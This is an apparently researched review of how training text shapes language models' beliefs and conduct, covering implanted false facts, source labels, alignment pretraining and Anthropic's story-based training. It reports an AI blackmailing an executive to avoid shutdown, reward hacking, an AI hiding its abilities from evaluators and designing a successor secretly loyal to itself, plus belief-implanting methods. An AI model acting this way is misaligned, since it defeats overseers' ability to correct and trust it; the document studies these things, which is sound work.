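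In another experiment, the researchers first trained the model on 40,000 paraphrases of a blog post about synthetic document fine-tuning, the method used to implant the false facts. The false beliefs they then implanted were just as strong. The original Llama model also rated the documents on most topics as looking highly machine-generated, often nearly as much as documents with a warning at the top, but it still learned from them.

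A plausible explanation is that a disclaimer above an article about baking does not change which token comes next in the article. The model still has to predict "450°F", and the simplest way to improve is to make that temperature more probable whenever the subject is cakes. It could instead learn to predict 450°F only below a disclaimer, but few of the accompanying web pages in the fine-tuning data discuss oven temperatures, so this distinction would barely improve its predictions. Pretraining data contain many real recipes, so the distinction would help more there. A disclaimer might therefore work better in pretraining than it did in these experiments.

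In *Epistemic Goggles*, Penman (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on documents with strongly worded notices before and after each one stating that it was fictional. Overall, the trained models identified the claims as fictional only about 9% of the time. Penman then trained on unlabeled documents, using a small additional network to correct the gradients. This network had learned from other documents which corrections would make the model answer like a copy told in its prompt that the text was fictional.

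| Training | Ed Sheeran won Olympic gold in the 100 metres (%) | An invented dentist (%) | 24 invented novelists (%) | 50 other invented subjects (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlabeled documents | 22 | 30 | 1 | 7 |
| Documents labeled as fictional | 22 | 0 | 1 | 12 |
| Unlabeled documents with corrected gradients | 94 | 76 | 89 | 94 |

The figures are the share of answers that treated the claim as false. Labels did not clearly increase that share compared with unlabeled documents. Corrected gradients increased it greatly, and the models still retained what the documents contained. So a model's weights can store a story along with the fact that it is fictional, but ordinary fine-tuning on a labeled document usually fails to store both.

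This failure is specific to training. A source's credibility affects models' answers when it is in the prompt, and Schuster and colleagues found that this holds even when models are allowed not to choose between conflicting claims.

### Training a model to pretend

Slocum and colleagues did find one simple way to prevent belief. They trained the model on synthetic conversations instead of documents. Each conversation began with a system prompt (instructions that come before the user's first message) that gave the false account in full, stated that it was false, and told the model to pretend it was true. The assistant's replies then treated the account as true. When the researchers tested the model without the system prompt, it did not believe the false facts in any of the four groups.

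Without the instruction to pretend, conversations could implant beliefs as effectively as documents did, as long as the model trained on both the user's messages and the assistant's replies. When the researchers put a similar instruction at the top of documents, it prevented belief in the egregious facts and substantially lowered scores on context comparison, but the model still believed the more plausible facts.

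Slocum and colleagues suggest that the model learned to play a role. They hypothesize that training on the pretend conversations changes a part of the model that handles role-play but not the part it uses to answer truthfully. Ordinary documents, even those with disclaimers, would change the truthful part because they don't prompt the model to play a role. This hypothesis fits the results, but the researchers did not identify two such parts inside the model.

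Research on inoculation prompting offers a related explanation that doesn't require a separate part for role-play. In this technique, developers train a model on examples of an unwanted trait while explicitly requesting the trait in the prompt, and the model then shows less of it when the request is absent. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) proposes that the request already produces much of the desired output, so training has less reason to change the model's general behavior. A different paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), includes a simple mathematical model of the process. Adapted to belief, the idea is roughly

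change in belief without the instruction ≈ k × (target level − level the instruction alone produces).

The target level is how often the training conversations treat the false fact as true. The factor k, usually between 0 and 1, is the share of the training effect that carries over to prompts without the instruction. If telling the model to pretend already makes it answer as the conversations do, the bracket is close to zero and the model has little left to learn from training. A disclaimer isn't an instruction to repeat the false claim, so the bracket stays large.

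One of Slocum's other tests supports the first half of this account, that an instruction can produce most of the desired answers without any training. When the researchers told an unmodified model to pretend that a false fact was true, it did well on open-ended and multiple-choice questions but abandoned the fact when told to scrutinize its beliefs.

The long disclaimer is harder to explain this way. It also summarized the false account, which should have made the rest of the document easier to predict and left less to learn, but the model still came to believe the plausible facts. A summary in advance is therefore not enough to prevent belief. The instruction to act as if the account were true seems to matter, as does the conversation format. No experiment has yet separated the effect of role-play from the effect of having less to learn.

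### Fiction as labeled text and as pretence

These results suggest two different predictions about novels. The words "a novel" on a title page label the text as unreal, but such labels did little to stop models from believing plausible claims, so a novel might still influence what a model believes about real machines. If the model instead processes a story as a performance, writing what a narrator or character would say, the story might have much less influence on those beliefs.

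Pretraining on a novel matches neither experiment exactly. A novel is a document, with no user, assistant or instruction to pretend, and in documents even an explicit instruction protected the model only partly. But the synthetic documents were written as factual accounts, with an added notice that contradicted everything after it. A novel has signs of fiction throughout, and the model has trained on many other novels. The words on its title page have also appeared many times in the pretraining data, whereas the experimenters' disclaimers were new to the model. The experiments with random tags suggest that a familiar mark that has often accompanied inconsistent text should reduce learning more than a new warning, however clear the warning is.

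Models do learn that some things exist only in stories. The researchers behind *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* tested this by asking whether various entities were real or fictional. They calculated

reality separation = average P("real") for 24 real entities − average P("real") for 24 fictional ones.

A score of 1 means that the model tells real and fictional entities apart perfectly, and 0 means that it can't tell them apart at all. The fictional entities included Hogwarts from *Harry Potter* and the Tyrell Corporation from *Blade Runner*. The original Qwen3-8B separated the two groups well, but models given ordinary synthetic document fine-tuning lost much of this ability. The experiments on disclaimers may therefore exaggerate how easily a model confuses fiction with fact.

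A model can learn that Hogwarts is invented from the many non-fiction texts that describe it as the setting of a series of novels. Far less text is likely to contradict a general idea found in novels, such as the idea that intelligent machines resist being switched off. A model could therefore correctly classify a ship's computer in a novel as fictional and still absorb the idea that real machines would resist being switched off.

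Pretence may also protect the model only in its usual role. The tests after the pretend conversations used ordinary prompts. The first of the two papers on inoculation prompting suggests that a trained trait may remain available and appear when given a suitable cue. If stories work the same way, asking the model to play a rebellious machine could still make it act like the ship's computer.

### From implanted beliefs to conduct

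The 24 facts concerned subjects such as gravity, baking and golf. None described how AI assistants behave, and the researchers say they didn't test larger belief systems or beliefs about values. Their models did act on what they believed, for example by setting an oven to 450°F, but using a fact to carry out a task doesn't show that a belief about AI changes what a model is inclined to do.

*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* describes models trained on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis. The documents changed the models' attitudes on directly related questions but not their behavior in later tasks. Training on politically slanted conversations did influence models' behavior in such tasks.

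*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tested a belief about reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in the scoring system to get a high score without doing the task as intended. Training that rewards this can make a model misbehave more widely. The researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents, some 200 million tokens, which presented reward hacking as compatible with good behavior because it helps developers find flaws. They hoped that a model with this belief would not generalize from reward hacking to other misconduct. The documents did not prevent the wider misbehavior, even though much the same method had persuaded the same model of a claim about Roman concrete.

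## Source labels that a model reads in its prompt

A warning at the top of a training document did little to stop a model from treating plausible claims as true. But in a prompt, a source's name alone can change the model's answer. Schuster and colleagues measured this by giving 13 open models, with 3 to 72 billion weights, pairs of tables that conflicted on one fact.

One table might give Sarah Kim's date of birth as October 15, 1986, and cite the Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights. The other gives August 14, 1987, and cites a social media user. The model has to pick a date. Sarah Kim and both sources are invented, so the model can't use prior knowledge to choose. The researchers used 7,440 such pairs and showed each in both orders, because many models tend to pick a table because of its position.

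They first asked each question with no sources attached, then added the sources and measured the change:

source preference = P(answer A | sources shown) − P(answer A | no sources).

If a model gives the 1986 date a probability of 0.50 without sources, and 0.62 when the prompt attributes that date to the registry and a different date to the user, the registry's advantage is 12 percentage points. Subtracting the probability without sources removes any bias the model already had toward a particular date.

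### Which sources win

Government agencies came first in the overall ranking, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both government agencies and newspapers to either individuals or social media users. Every model also preferred a table with any source to one marked "No source available".

The order of the sources was consistent, but some margins were small. In Gemma-3-4B, one of the smaller models, a government agency had an advantage of 29.6 points over no source but only 3.4 points over a social media user. High-circulation newspapers beat low-circulation ones, and users with many followers beat users with few. Academic titles had only a weak effect.

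Repetition easily overturned the ranking. The researchers set one government table against social media claims in three arrangements:

| Social media version | Average change in preference (points) | Version the models favored |
|---|---|---|
| Two identical tables from different users | 33.9 | Social media |
| Two identical tables from the same user | 30.0 | Social media |
| One table naming two users | 6.2 | Government |

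A second source made little difference unless the table appeared again, and the models preferred a repeated table even when both copies came from the same source. When the researchers told the models to assess credibility and ignore repetition, the government ranked higher, but only the largest Llama model fully returned to its original ranking. A model could therefore favor two copies of one forum post over a research institute's report in its prompt.

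These models answered with a single letter, without reasoning first. The two versions were also equally plausible, so the source could influence the models' choice more than it could if they already had a firm answer.

### Sources with a stated accuracy

A model has to infer how reliable a source is from a name like "Civil Registry." In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, Ravikiran and Vohra (2026) stated the source's reliability as a number instead. They asked four models 5,000 multiple-choice questions in English and four Indian languages, then asked them again with a sentence that always attributed a wrong answer to a source, such as "A source that is correct 90% of the time chose option X."

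Their measure leaves out questions that the model would have got wrong anyway:

switch rate = (right answers that change to X) / (right answers without the hint).

The denominator includes only questions to which the model also gave a valid answer after the hint.

| Model | Source right 20% of the time | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 1.3% | 8.8% | 58.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 2.1% | 20.3% |
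| GPT-5.4 | 7.4% | 7.0% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.3% | 28.2% | 25.9% |

The source's stated accuracy made a very large difference to Gemma's answers and hardly any to GPT-5.4's. Qwen followed the source about a quarter of the time, whatever its stated accuracy. Describing the source in words could also have a strong effect. Across the four models, the switch rate was 41.1% when "a subject expert" had chosen the wrong option and 12.5% when "most people" had.

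Without a hint, GPT-5.4 answered only 46.0% of the questions correctly, so a source that really was right 90% of the time would usually have been a better guide than its own judgment. Its steadiness therefore doesn't show good judgment. The source misled the models only because the researchers always assigned it a wrong answer. They didn't measure how often a model switches to option X for no particular reason, so the smallest rates in the table may be noise.

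*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) found that newer models (two versions of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5) followed a false answer more often as the source's stated accuracy rose. When the user and a credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually sided with the source. The models differed widely in how often they changed their answers. In a test that mixed helpful and misleading suggestions, Sonnet 5 adopted a trustworthy source's answer 98% of the time and Opus 5 only 27%.

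### Sources that are right at chance or never

A model can give more weight to better sources and still give far too much weight to bad ones. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues, 2026) tested for this by comparing models with an ideal reasoner. Each question had four options. The prompt told the model which option a predictor had picked, and that the predictor is correct with probability r and otherwise picks one of the three wrong options at random.

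If that option is right, the predictor names it with probability r. If it is wrong, the predictor names it with probability (1 − r)/3. By Bayes' rule, the ratio of the two determines how far the hint should move a reader:

ideal shift in log-odds = log[3r / (1 − r)].

The log-odds of an option with probability p are log[p/(1 − p)], which is 0 at 50% and about 1 at 73%. At r = 25%, the predictor does no better than chance, so the ideal shift is 0. Below 25%, the shift is negative because the predictor's pick is evidence against the option, and at 0% the pick rules the option out.

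The researchers sampled hundreds of answers per question from two small models, Qwen 3.5-2B and Gemma 4-E2B, which reasoned before they answered.

| Declared accuracy | Ideal shift | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −∞ | +1.72 | +2.00 |
| 5% | −1.85 | +1.52 | +2.53 |
| 25% | 0 | +1.59 | +2.70 |
| 75% | +2.20 | +1.68 | +3.30 |
| 95% | +4.04 | +1.91 | +3.99 |

Both models moved toward the named option at every level of declared accuracy. With a predictor that is never right, the option's average probability rose from 49% to 73% in Gemma and to 79% in Qwen. As the declared accuracy rose from 5% to 95%, the shift grew by 0.40 in Gemma and 1.46 in Qwen, but it should have grown by 5.89.

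Both models moved away from an option when the prompt ruled it out directly. The sentence "A professor thinks the answer is not (X)" shifted Gemma by −1.5 and Qwen by −3.1. But the models did not infer that an option was wrong when the prompt said that the predictor who chose it is never right. Even a hint from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you" moved both models toward the option by about 0.44, compared with more than 2 for a hint from the user's dog.

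Guo and colleagues also put hints inside a mock web excerpt, with a warning not to rely on the suggested answer. The warning reduced the shift by one to two units but never eliminated it. Mentioning an answer seems to pull these models toward it, and information about the source seems to strengthen or weaken that pull. Larger models may be better at discounting unreliable sources. The 31-billion-parameter Gemma in Ravikiran and Vohra's audit rarely followed a source with a stated accuracy of 20%, although that test counted only complete changes of answer and would have missed smaller shifts.

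### Training a model to trust a tag

Training can make a model trust a marker in its prompt much more. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* aimed to make a single model believe any statement inside a "facts" tag. It trained Qwen3-8B to predict documents that took a false statement for granted, each preceded by that statement in the tag. After training on many different statements, it tested the model on new ones, such as that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas. A model that believes this should give a high figure when asked for the elevation of Canada's capital.

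The belief rate is the share of answers that act on the statement without citing the tag or the prompt as its source. On simple questions, it was 0.09 for the original model, 0.65 after training on 100 facts, and 0.86 after training on 10,000.

Part of this increase comes from a change in what the model mentions. In a smaller experiment, the original model acted on the tagged statement in 30% of its answers, and did so without citing the tag in 8% of its answers. After training on 40 facts, with 500 documents for each, these figures rose to 57% and 32%. The trained models also gave up tagged facts under user pressure more readily than models fine-tuned on the fact itself.

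The researchers deliberately taught the model this trust, so it is not evidence that models naturally defer to authoritative labels. Because the documents always agreed with the tag, relying on it always improved the model's predictions. In Krasheninnikov's experiment, the model learned how much to trust the random tags in a similar way, but those tags affected what it learned from later text.

A side result shows how believing a statement in the prompt can differ from learning it. The researchers compared three learning rates, which set how far each training step moves the weights. At all three, the model came to believe false statements inside the tag, but it believed them without the tag only at the two higher rates. The tag may have left the model less to learn from the document, as with inoculation prompting. The number of documents may matter too, since the main training set had only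 about 500 per fact, and Slocum's implanted beliefs usually took thousands.

### Judging a source and learning from it

Even when its prompt names a source, a model may be able to judge that source but make little use of its judgment. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, told them that a real news site had given a certain figure, and asked again. The correlation between the size of each change in answer and the site's reliability score was only about 0.03, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Larger and newer models did no better.

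When the researchers asked the models to rate the sites' reliability, the ratings correlated at 0.41 with the published scores, so the models had some information about the sites. Having the models rate a site first raised the correlation between reliability and change of answer, but only to about 0.09. Schuster and colleagues found a similar mismatch when they asked models which of two sources was more credible. In 38 of 195 comparisons, the model's reply significantly favored one kind of source, while its choices between conflicting tables favored the other.

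The labels with the strongest effects, such as "expert" or "90%", directly stated the source's expertise or accuracy. When a label only names a news site, the model has to recall how reliable that site is. Pages in pretraining data are more like the labels that only name a site, since few web pages state how often their publisher is right.

Some of the source preferences seen in prompts may also arise during post-training, too late to affect pretraining. *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2026) compared how much a correct claim helps a model when it comes from the user and when it comes from a document. A ratio above 1 means that the user's claim helps more. For Llama models, the average ratio fell from 1.19 before post-training to 0.85 after it, so the preference shifted from users to documents. Qwen3 models already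 favored documents, and post-training strengthened this preference. The study did not compare good documents with bad ones, but it shows that post-training can change how a model treats sources.

A model answering from a prompt can use the label directly, whereas in training a label can reduce learning only by changing the model's predictions or the gradients. Slocum and colleagues found that disclaimers did not reduce learning of plausible claims, even though the model recognized the labeled documents as false. Recognizing that a source is unreliable is therefore a different ability from learning less from it.

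## Models pretrained on more or less writing about AI

Most of the experiments so far used text about bakers, bridges and invented people. They show how a model learns from text in general, but Alexander Turner's 2025 post gives a reason to think that text about AI has a further effect. Turner's concern is that a model trained on text predicting misaligned AI (systems that pursue aims their developers did not intend) may come to behave like such a system, because the text describes the kind of thing the model is. He calls this self-fulfilling misalignment, since the prediction would help to bring about what it predicts.

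Turner's main example is a sincere blog post arguing that powerful models will probably have bad goals. But Turner also cites a study that tried to trace a model's stated preference for staying switched on back to its training data. The most influential text was a script featuring HAL 9000, the computer from *2001*. One reader pointed out that the next most influential was a story about an exhausted man facing a snake, with no AI in it, so a model can evidently learn about self-preservation from stories of any kind.

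In comments to Transformer, Turner put more emphasis on sincere writing, noting that the misbehavior of real models closely matches what blog posts and research papers had described. They may match because the writers were right, or because researchers find only the behavior they look for. But Anthropic reported that Claude 4, during training, sometimes took on the role of a deceptive AI from the company's own research, probably because it had trained on published transcripts of those experiments. Turner still calls the general problem "pretty hypothetical".

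### Four models with different training text

*Alignment Pretraining*, by Cameron Tice, Puria Radmard and colleagues, reports the first controlled test of Turner's idea. The team compared four models, each with 6.9 billion weights and each pretrained on 500 billion tokens of web text, with another 50 billion in midtraining:

- The unfiltered model trained on the text as it was.
- The filtered model trained on the same text without most of the writing about AI.
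- The misalignment model trained on the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents in which AI systems behave badly.
- The alignment model trained on the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents in which AI systems behave well.

The synthetic documents made up about 1% of the training text for the last two models.

The filter was a blocklist with two parts. The first removed any document that mentioned a fictional villain such as HAL 9000 or Skynet, an AI company, an AI safety organization, or a technical term such as "large language models". The second removed documents that combined a word for an intelligent machine with a hostile word, such as "robot" and "kills". Together they removed 9.3% of the pretraining text and 7.9% of the midtraining text, which the team replaced by repeating documents that had passed the filter.

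The team wanted to miss as little as possible with the list, so they also removed plenty of harmless text. One removed document reported on a public meeting about the ethics of military AI, and another was a podcast transcript in which the host advertises a course on networking.

To test the models, the team had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 questions, each posing a dilemma with an aligned and a misaligned option. In one, an AI finds a security flaw that would let it copy its own weights to an outside server, and it can either report the flaw or exploit it. Claude based 2,671 questions on articles and podcast transcripts about AI safety and the other 1,503 on a textbook. The synthetic documents covered only the article questions, with about 2,800 documents of each kind per question. The textbook questions therefore test whether an effect extends to dilemmas that the documents don't cover.

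The table gives the share of misaligned choices before post-training. Its last two rows come from extra models that trained on synthetic documents only in a short final stage, with about a tenth as much synthetic text.

| Model | Article questions (%) | Textbook questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7 | 39.6 |
| Filtered | 30.9 | 21.7 |
| Misalignment documents throughout | 50.8 | 40.1 |
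| Alignment documents throughout | 9.2 | 5.9 |
| Misalignment documents only at the end | 73.5 | 67.9 |
| Alignment documents only at the end | 0.9 | 0.6 |

### What changed the models' choices

Removing the text about AI lowered the rate of misaligned choices from 45% to 31% on the article questions, and by slightly more on the textbook questions. Ignorance alone can't explain this, because a model that knew nothing about AI and guessed would choose the misaligned option half the time, and the filtered model chose it much less often. It may have fallen back on what it had learned about how responsible people behave.

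Small models also tend to favor an option because of its position. Suppose position decides a share b of the answers, and the model picks the misaligned option in a share m of the rest. The team presented each question in both orders, so

observed rate = b/2 + (1 − b)m.

Position bias probably explains little of the gap. It pulls the observed rate toward 50%, and it was strongest in the unfiltered model. But with most prompts, the models chose the first option between 40% and 60% of the time. At 60%, b is 0.2, and the unfiltered model's underlying rate would be 43%, compared with the observed 45%.

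The filter removed neutral technical writing along with warnings about AI and stories about AI villains. The 14-point difference is the combined effect of removing all of these, so it is harder to tell which texts mattered. The team also trained each model only once.

Adding misalignment documents throughout training raised the rate on article questions from 45% to 51% but left the rate on textbook questions at 40%. When the documents came only at the end, the rate on textbook questions rose to 68%. Text about misaligned AI can therefore have an effect beyond the particular dilemmas it covers, at least when it is concentrated near the end of training. The misalignment model also became less misaligned early in midtraining, while it was still training on misalignment documents, and the researchers have no clear explanation for this.

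The alignment documents had a much larger effect, which extended to the textbook questions. Many of these documents describe an AI that considers deceiving people or taking power and then decides against it. A text can discuss these dangers at length and still make a model less likely to choose such actions. This suggests that what the AI does in a text influences a model more than whether the text mentions danger, which matters for sincere writing about AI risk.

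These numbers measure something between what a model believes and how it is disposed to act. The prompt told the model that it was an AI, described a situation and asked it to choose an option by letter. The team says the questions measure how a model predicts that an AI assistant will behave. A model could choose the misaligned option because it expects AI systems to act that way in such stories, and no model had to carry out its choice. *Taken out of context* found that models could describe a chatbot's behavior long before they could act it out, so the effect on models' actions might be smaller than the effect on their answers.

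### Whether post-training overrides pretraining

The AI Futures Project thinks pretraining is a minor influence, largely because of how existing assistants behave. Claude mostly acts like the helpful assistant Anthropic trained it to be, and it seems to share Anthropic's interest in animal rights, which is rare among internet writers and fictional robots. When Claude misbehaves, for instance by flattering users, the group usually attributes this to what post-training rewarded.

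The group also cites a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic trained Claude on fake documents about Claude. Documents saying that Claude constantly reward hacks made it do so more often than documents saying that it never does. Every form of post-training that addressed the model's behavior sharply reduced this tendency, though a slight increase remained in one condition. The group adds that fine-tuning makes such documents far more prominent than they would be in a pretraining corpus, where one more story would make little difference.

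Tice and colleagues post-trained all their models the same way, first on 2.15 million example conversations and then on 270,000 pairs of better and worse replies. Afterwards, they tested the models with several system prompts. One was only "You are an AI assistant", and another described the assistant as helpful, honest and harmless.

| Model after post-training | Article questions, plain prompt (%) | Article questions, "helpful, honest, and harmless" prompt (%) | Textbook questions, plain prompt (%) |
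|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 41.0 | 33.5 | 38.8 |
| Filtered | 31.4 | 27.7 | 25.7 |
| Misalignment documents throughout | 26.8 | 20.9 | 19.1 |
| Alignment documents throughout | 12.4 | 9.3 | 9.6 |
| Misalignment documents only at the end | 47.5 | 42.6 | 42.6 |
| Alignment documents only at the end | 14.4 | 9.4 | 13.5 |

Post-training didn't erase the effects of pretraining. With the plain prompt, the gap between the unfiltered and filtered models on article questions shrank only from 14 points to 10, and the alignment model kept most of its lead. If pretraining had only a slight influence on these choices, identical post-training should have brought the models much closer together.

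But this post-training was mild. Its safety examples mostly dealt with misuse, such as requests for dangerous information, whereas the test questions are about deception, power and human oversight. It also left out reinforcement learning on hard tasks, which the AI Futures Project expects to shape models' values more and more. The objection is that post-training overrides the effects of pretraining when it addresses the behavior being tested, which this post-training mostly did not do.

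Results from other models support the objection. OLMo-2 7B and OLMo-3 7B, two open models of similar size that did not train on these synthetic documents, made misaligned choices on 13.0% and 13.6% of the article questions with the plain prompt, close to the alignment model's 12.4%. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, with the longer prompt, had a misalignment rate below 1%. These models differ from Tice's in much more than post-training, so the comparison doesn't show what lowered their rates. But a model evidently doesn't need the alignment documents to do well on this test.

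The results for the misalignment model don't fully support either side. Before post-training, it made more misaligned choices than the unfiltered model, but afterwards it made fewer (27% against 41%). The researchers suggest that a model that sees a lot of bad behavior early on may represent it more distinctly, which would make it easier for post-training to remove. If so, writing about dangerous AI could help developers in some circumstances. But when the misalignment documents came at the end, the model remained more misaligned than the unfiltered one.

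Fine-tuning the post-trained models on multiple-choice questions and Python code left their rates of misaligned choices about the same. (An early draft of *Alignment Pretraining* reported that some models slid back toward their rates before post-training, but the researchers withdrew this finding after a larger test.) When the researchers instead fine-tuned the models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports, all four became broadly misaligned. The alignment documents did not consistently protect against this, even though the fine-tuning data were tiny compared with the pretraining text.

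Later studies also have conflicting results. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) summarizes several that trained models on documents about good AI conduct between pretraining and post-training. In one, the benefits survived reinforcement learning. In another, the benefits tended to disappear when the model learned to reason through problems, and the documents brought no clear improvement on more realistic tasks. The results seem to depend heavily on the details of post-training.

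Pretraining and post-training may also have different roles. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports that fine-tuning models on human-written documents that its method had linked to misaligned behavior did not produce coherent misalignment. When the same content was converted into instructions and replies for fine-tuning, one model, Gemma 3, gave misaligned answers up to 10.4% of the time while remaining mostly coherent, compared with 4.0% for similar pairs based on random documents. One interpretation in the paper is that pretraining forms a character and fine-tuning attaches it to the assistant. If this is right, each stage's share of the influence isn't fixed, because post-training can draw on what the model learned in pretraining.

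### Papers, news and fiction in one mixture

The main experiment doesn't separate sincere writing from fiction, so it can't show which has more influence. The blocklist contained both Skynet, a fictional AI, and MIRI, an AI safety organization. The synthetic documents took six forms (research papers, news articles, lecture transcripts, textbook chapters, science fiction passages and film summaries), and the paper reports results only for the whole mixture.

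The questions all came from sincere writing about AI safety. This may bias the test in favor of such writing, though it doesn't show that sincere writing taught the models to answer them. The dilemmas are about monitoring, evaluations and successor models, which are common subjects on research blogs. A model that had picked up from films the idea that machines attack their makers might show little sign of it when asked how an AI should fill in a risk report.

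Comparing the six forms would not settle the matter either, because it would test whether the form of a text matters but not whether it matters that the author meant it. The synthetic papers and news articles describe events that never happened, and some are openly presented as hypothetical. The fiction often reads like a case study, because the team's instructions for every form were to explain what the AI did, why it did it and why it rejected the alternative. In one passage from a thriller, an AI named Nysa hides its abilities from evaluators, and much of the passage explains the incentives for doing so and the drawbacks of honesty. Real science fiction rarely includes so much explanation.

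The team tested fiction alone in a smaller experiment, adding two collections of stories about good AI to the midtraining text of filtered models. One contained 5,219 versions of public-domain fiction with kind AI characters written in, including a *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion. The other contained 28,872 stories about a virtuous being referred to by a newly invented token. Both collections reduced misaligned choices much less than the usual mixture of synthetic documents.

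This is the closest thing to a comparison of genres in pretraining research, and models did better with text that was mostly non-fictional in form. But the texts also differed in length and subject. Dividing the token counts by the number of texts gives averages of about 169,000 tokens for the rewritten fiction, 12,000 for the other stories and 740 for the documents in the main mixture. Most of a novel is about other characters, scenery and plot, while the short documents describe exactly the kind of dilemma in the test. The researchers give both differences as possible reasons for the result. They also suggest that a small model may be unable to generalize from kindness on a river journey to honesty during a safety evaluation.

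The stories about the invented being also had some effect. When the prompt told the model that it was this being instead of an AI, it made fewer misaligned choices than the unfiltered model. A model can therefore learn from fiction how a character behaves, and behave that way when asked to play the character. This looks more like imitation than belief, and suggests that fiction about AI would matter most when a prompt resembles the story.

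Hyperstition, a project that supplied stories for the research, is now "a bit more pessimistic about alignment fiction", according to its second progress report, *Special Persona Training*. The report describes better results with dense, direct text. This agrees with Slocum's finding that models believed false facts more firmly when documents stated them directly. In both cases, direct text could work better because it says more about the point in question, regardless of whether it looks reliable.

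Follow-up work in 2026 does not appear to have separated the genres. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* draws on the same collection of synthetic documents, again with the six genres mixed together.

### *AI 2027* as forecast and story

Real texts can be hard to sort as well. The AI Futures Project uses *AI 2027*, its scenario about the AI system Agent-4, to predict how companies will train AI and what values the resulting systems will have. The scenario is sincere writing about AI risk, but it narrates invented events. The group calls it "our story" in a footnote, and Transformer calls it a "doomsday story".

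Tice and colleagues used the whole of *AI 2027* as source material for their questions. In one passage, Agent-4 has to build its successor, Agent-5, and works on making it loyal to Agent-4. Claude turned this into a dilemma in which an AI can design a successor that accepts its developers' goals or one that secretly keeps the AI's own. Another model then rewrote the dilemma as a textbook chapter with an abstract. The same idea thus appeared as a forecast told as a story, a test question and an academic text.

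It is unclear whether a model would treat *AI 2027* more like a novel or a research paper. If it responds to register, as in the comparison of newspaper and novel style, it might learn from a page of narrative much as it would from a novel. It might treat the scenario more like a research paper if it responds instead to how well the text agrees with other writing about AI. The web address could also suggest research, but developers usually remove it before training.

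The AI Futures Project suggests that if its scenario turned out to be eerily accurate, a future AI might identify with the AI in it instead of with R2-D2 or the Terminator, although the group doesn't expect to be that accurate. It also reports one expert's view that the risk is greater for texts that name a specific model, because a later model might identify with it. Research papers often name real models, which novels rarely do. Sincere writing could therefore influence a model's conduct more than fiction does, even if reliability made no difference, because the model identifies with the one in the text. The transcripts that affected Claude 4 came from research on Anthropic's own models.

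To separate these explanations, researchers would need documents that describe the same AI making the same choice at the same length. Some would present the choice as a research finding and others as a story, and half of each kind would name the model being trained. Cost should not be a serious obstacle. Tice's team paid about $500 to generate roughly a billion synthetic tokens, and its short final training stage used only half that many. Even a complete training run cost about $35,000.

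## Anthropic's account of science fiction and its use of stories in training

Anthropic's account of its own models conflicts with the conclusion of the four-step argument that fiction has little influence on models. In May 2026, the company attributed a well-known case of misconduct by Claude to internet text about evil AI, and its researchers named science fiction as the likely source. They also reported that training models on new stories in which an AI behaves well had reduced such misconduct.

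### The blackmail test

The misconduct occurred in a staged scenario in which researchers gave Claude Opus 4 access to an invented company's email. The emails showed that an executive was about to shut the model down and was having an affair. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) names the company as Summit Bridge and the executive as Kyle Johnson. According to Fortune (2025), the model's only real options were to accept being replaced or attempt blackmail, and it usually threatened to reveal the affair. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports a blackmail rate of up to 96% and says that models from many other developers also misbehaved in such scenarios.

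Anthropic said on X that the behavior originally came from "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation" (quoted in Euronews, 2026). That description could cover news articles, essays and forum posts as well as fiction. In *Teaching Claude Why*, the technical post behind the statement, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) write more specifically that the model most likely learned what to expect of AIs from science fiction.

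Claude 4's safety training consisted mostly of ordinary chats, but in the blackmail test the model had to act on its own, using tools such as email. Kutasov and colleagues think that when safety training gives too little guidance, a model falls back on what it learned in pretraining. In their view, it treats the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continues it with the kind of AI character that usually appears in such stories.

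### Training on stories, principles and conversations

The researchers tried to change these expectations with new text. Much of it drew on Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and behave. For one experiment, a language model wrote stories about a superintelligent AI that follows the constitution. The stories were clearly fictional and did not focus on blackmail. The researchers trained a pretrained model on 14 million tokens of these stories and then on ordinary chats. They compared it with a copy trained only on the chats. Training on the stories significantly reduced misbehavior in honeypots, which are tests that tempt a model to do wrong.

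A second collection had about 12,000 stories, or 30 million tokens, and gave more space to the character's thoughts. The AI might set a boundary, cope with self-criticism or stay calm in a hard conversation, and the narration described how it made its decisions. The researchers mixed these stories with documents about the constitution in formats such as blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts. Training on the mixture reduced blackmail and other misbehavior in honeypot tests by a factor of 1.3 to 3 compared with training on the documents alone.

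They also trained models on conversations. In one set, the assistant met temptations much like those in the test and turned them down. In another, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice.

| Training text | Tokens | Misbehavior before (%) | Misbehavior after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations in which the assistant resists temptation | 30 million | 22 | 15 |
| The same, with the assistant explaining its values | About 30 million | 22 | 3 |
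| The same, with explanations and more examples | About 85 million | 22 | 1 |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | 22 | About 1 |
| Constitution documents with some stories | Over 300 million | Over 60 | 25 |
| Constitution documents with an emphasis on stories | Not reported | 65 | 19 |

The figures for conversations come from a finished assistant, Claude Sonnet 4, and are averaged over three honeypots: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. The figures for documents cover only blackmail, in models that had received much less safety training. The table therefore can't show whether conversations work better than documents.

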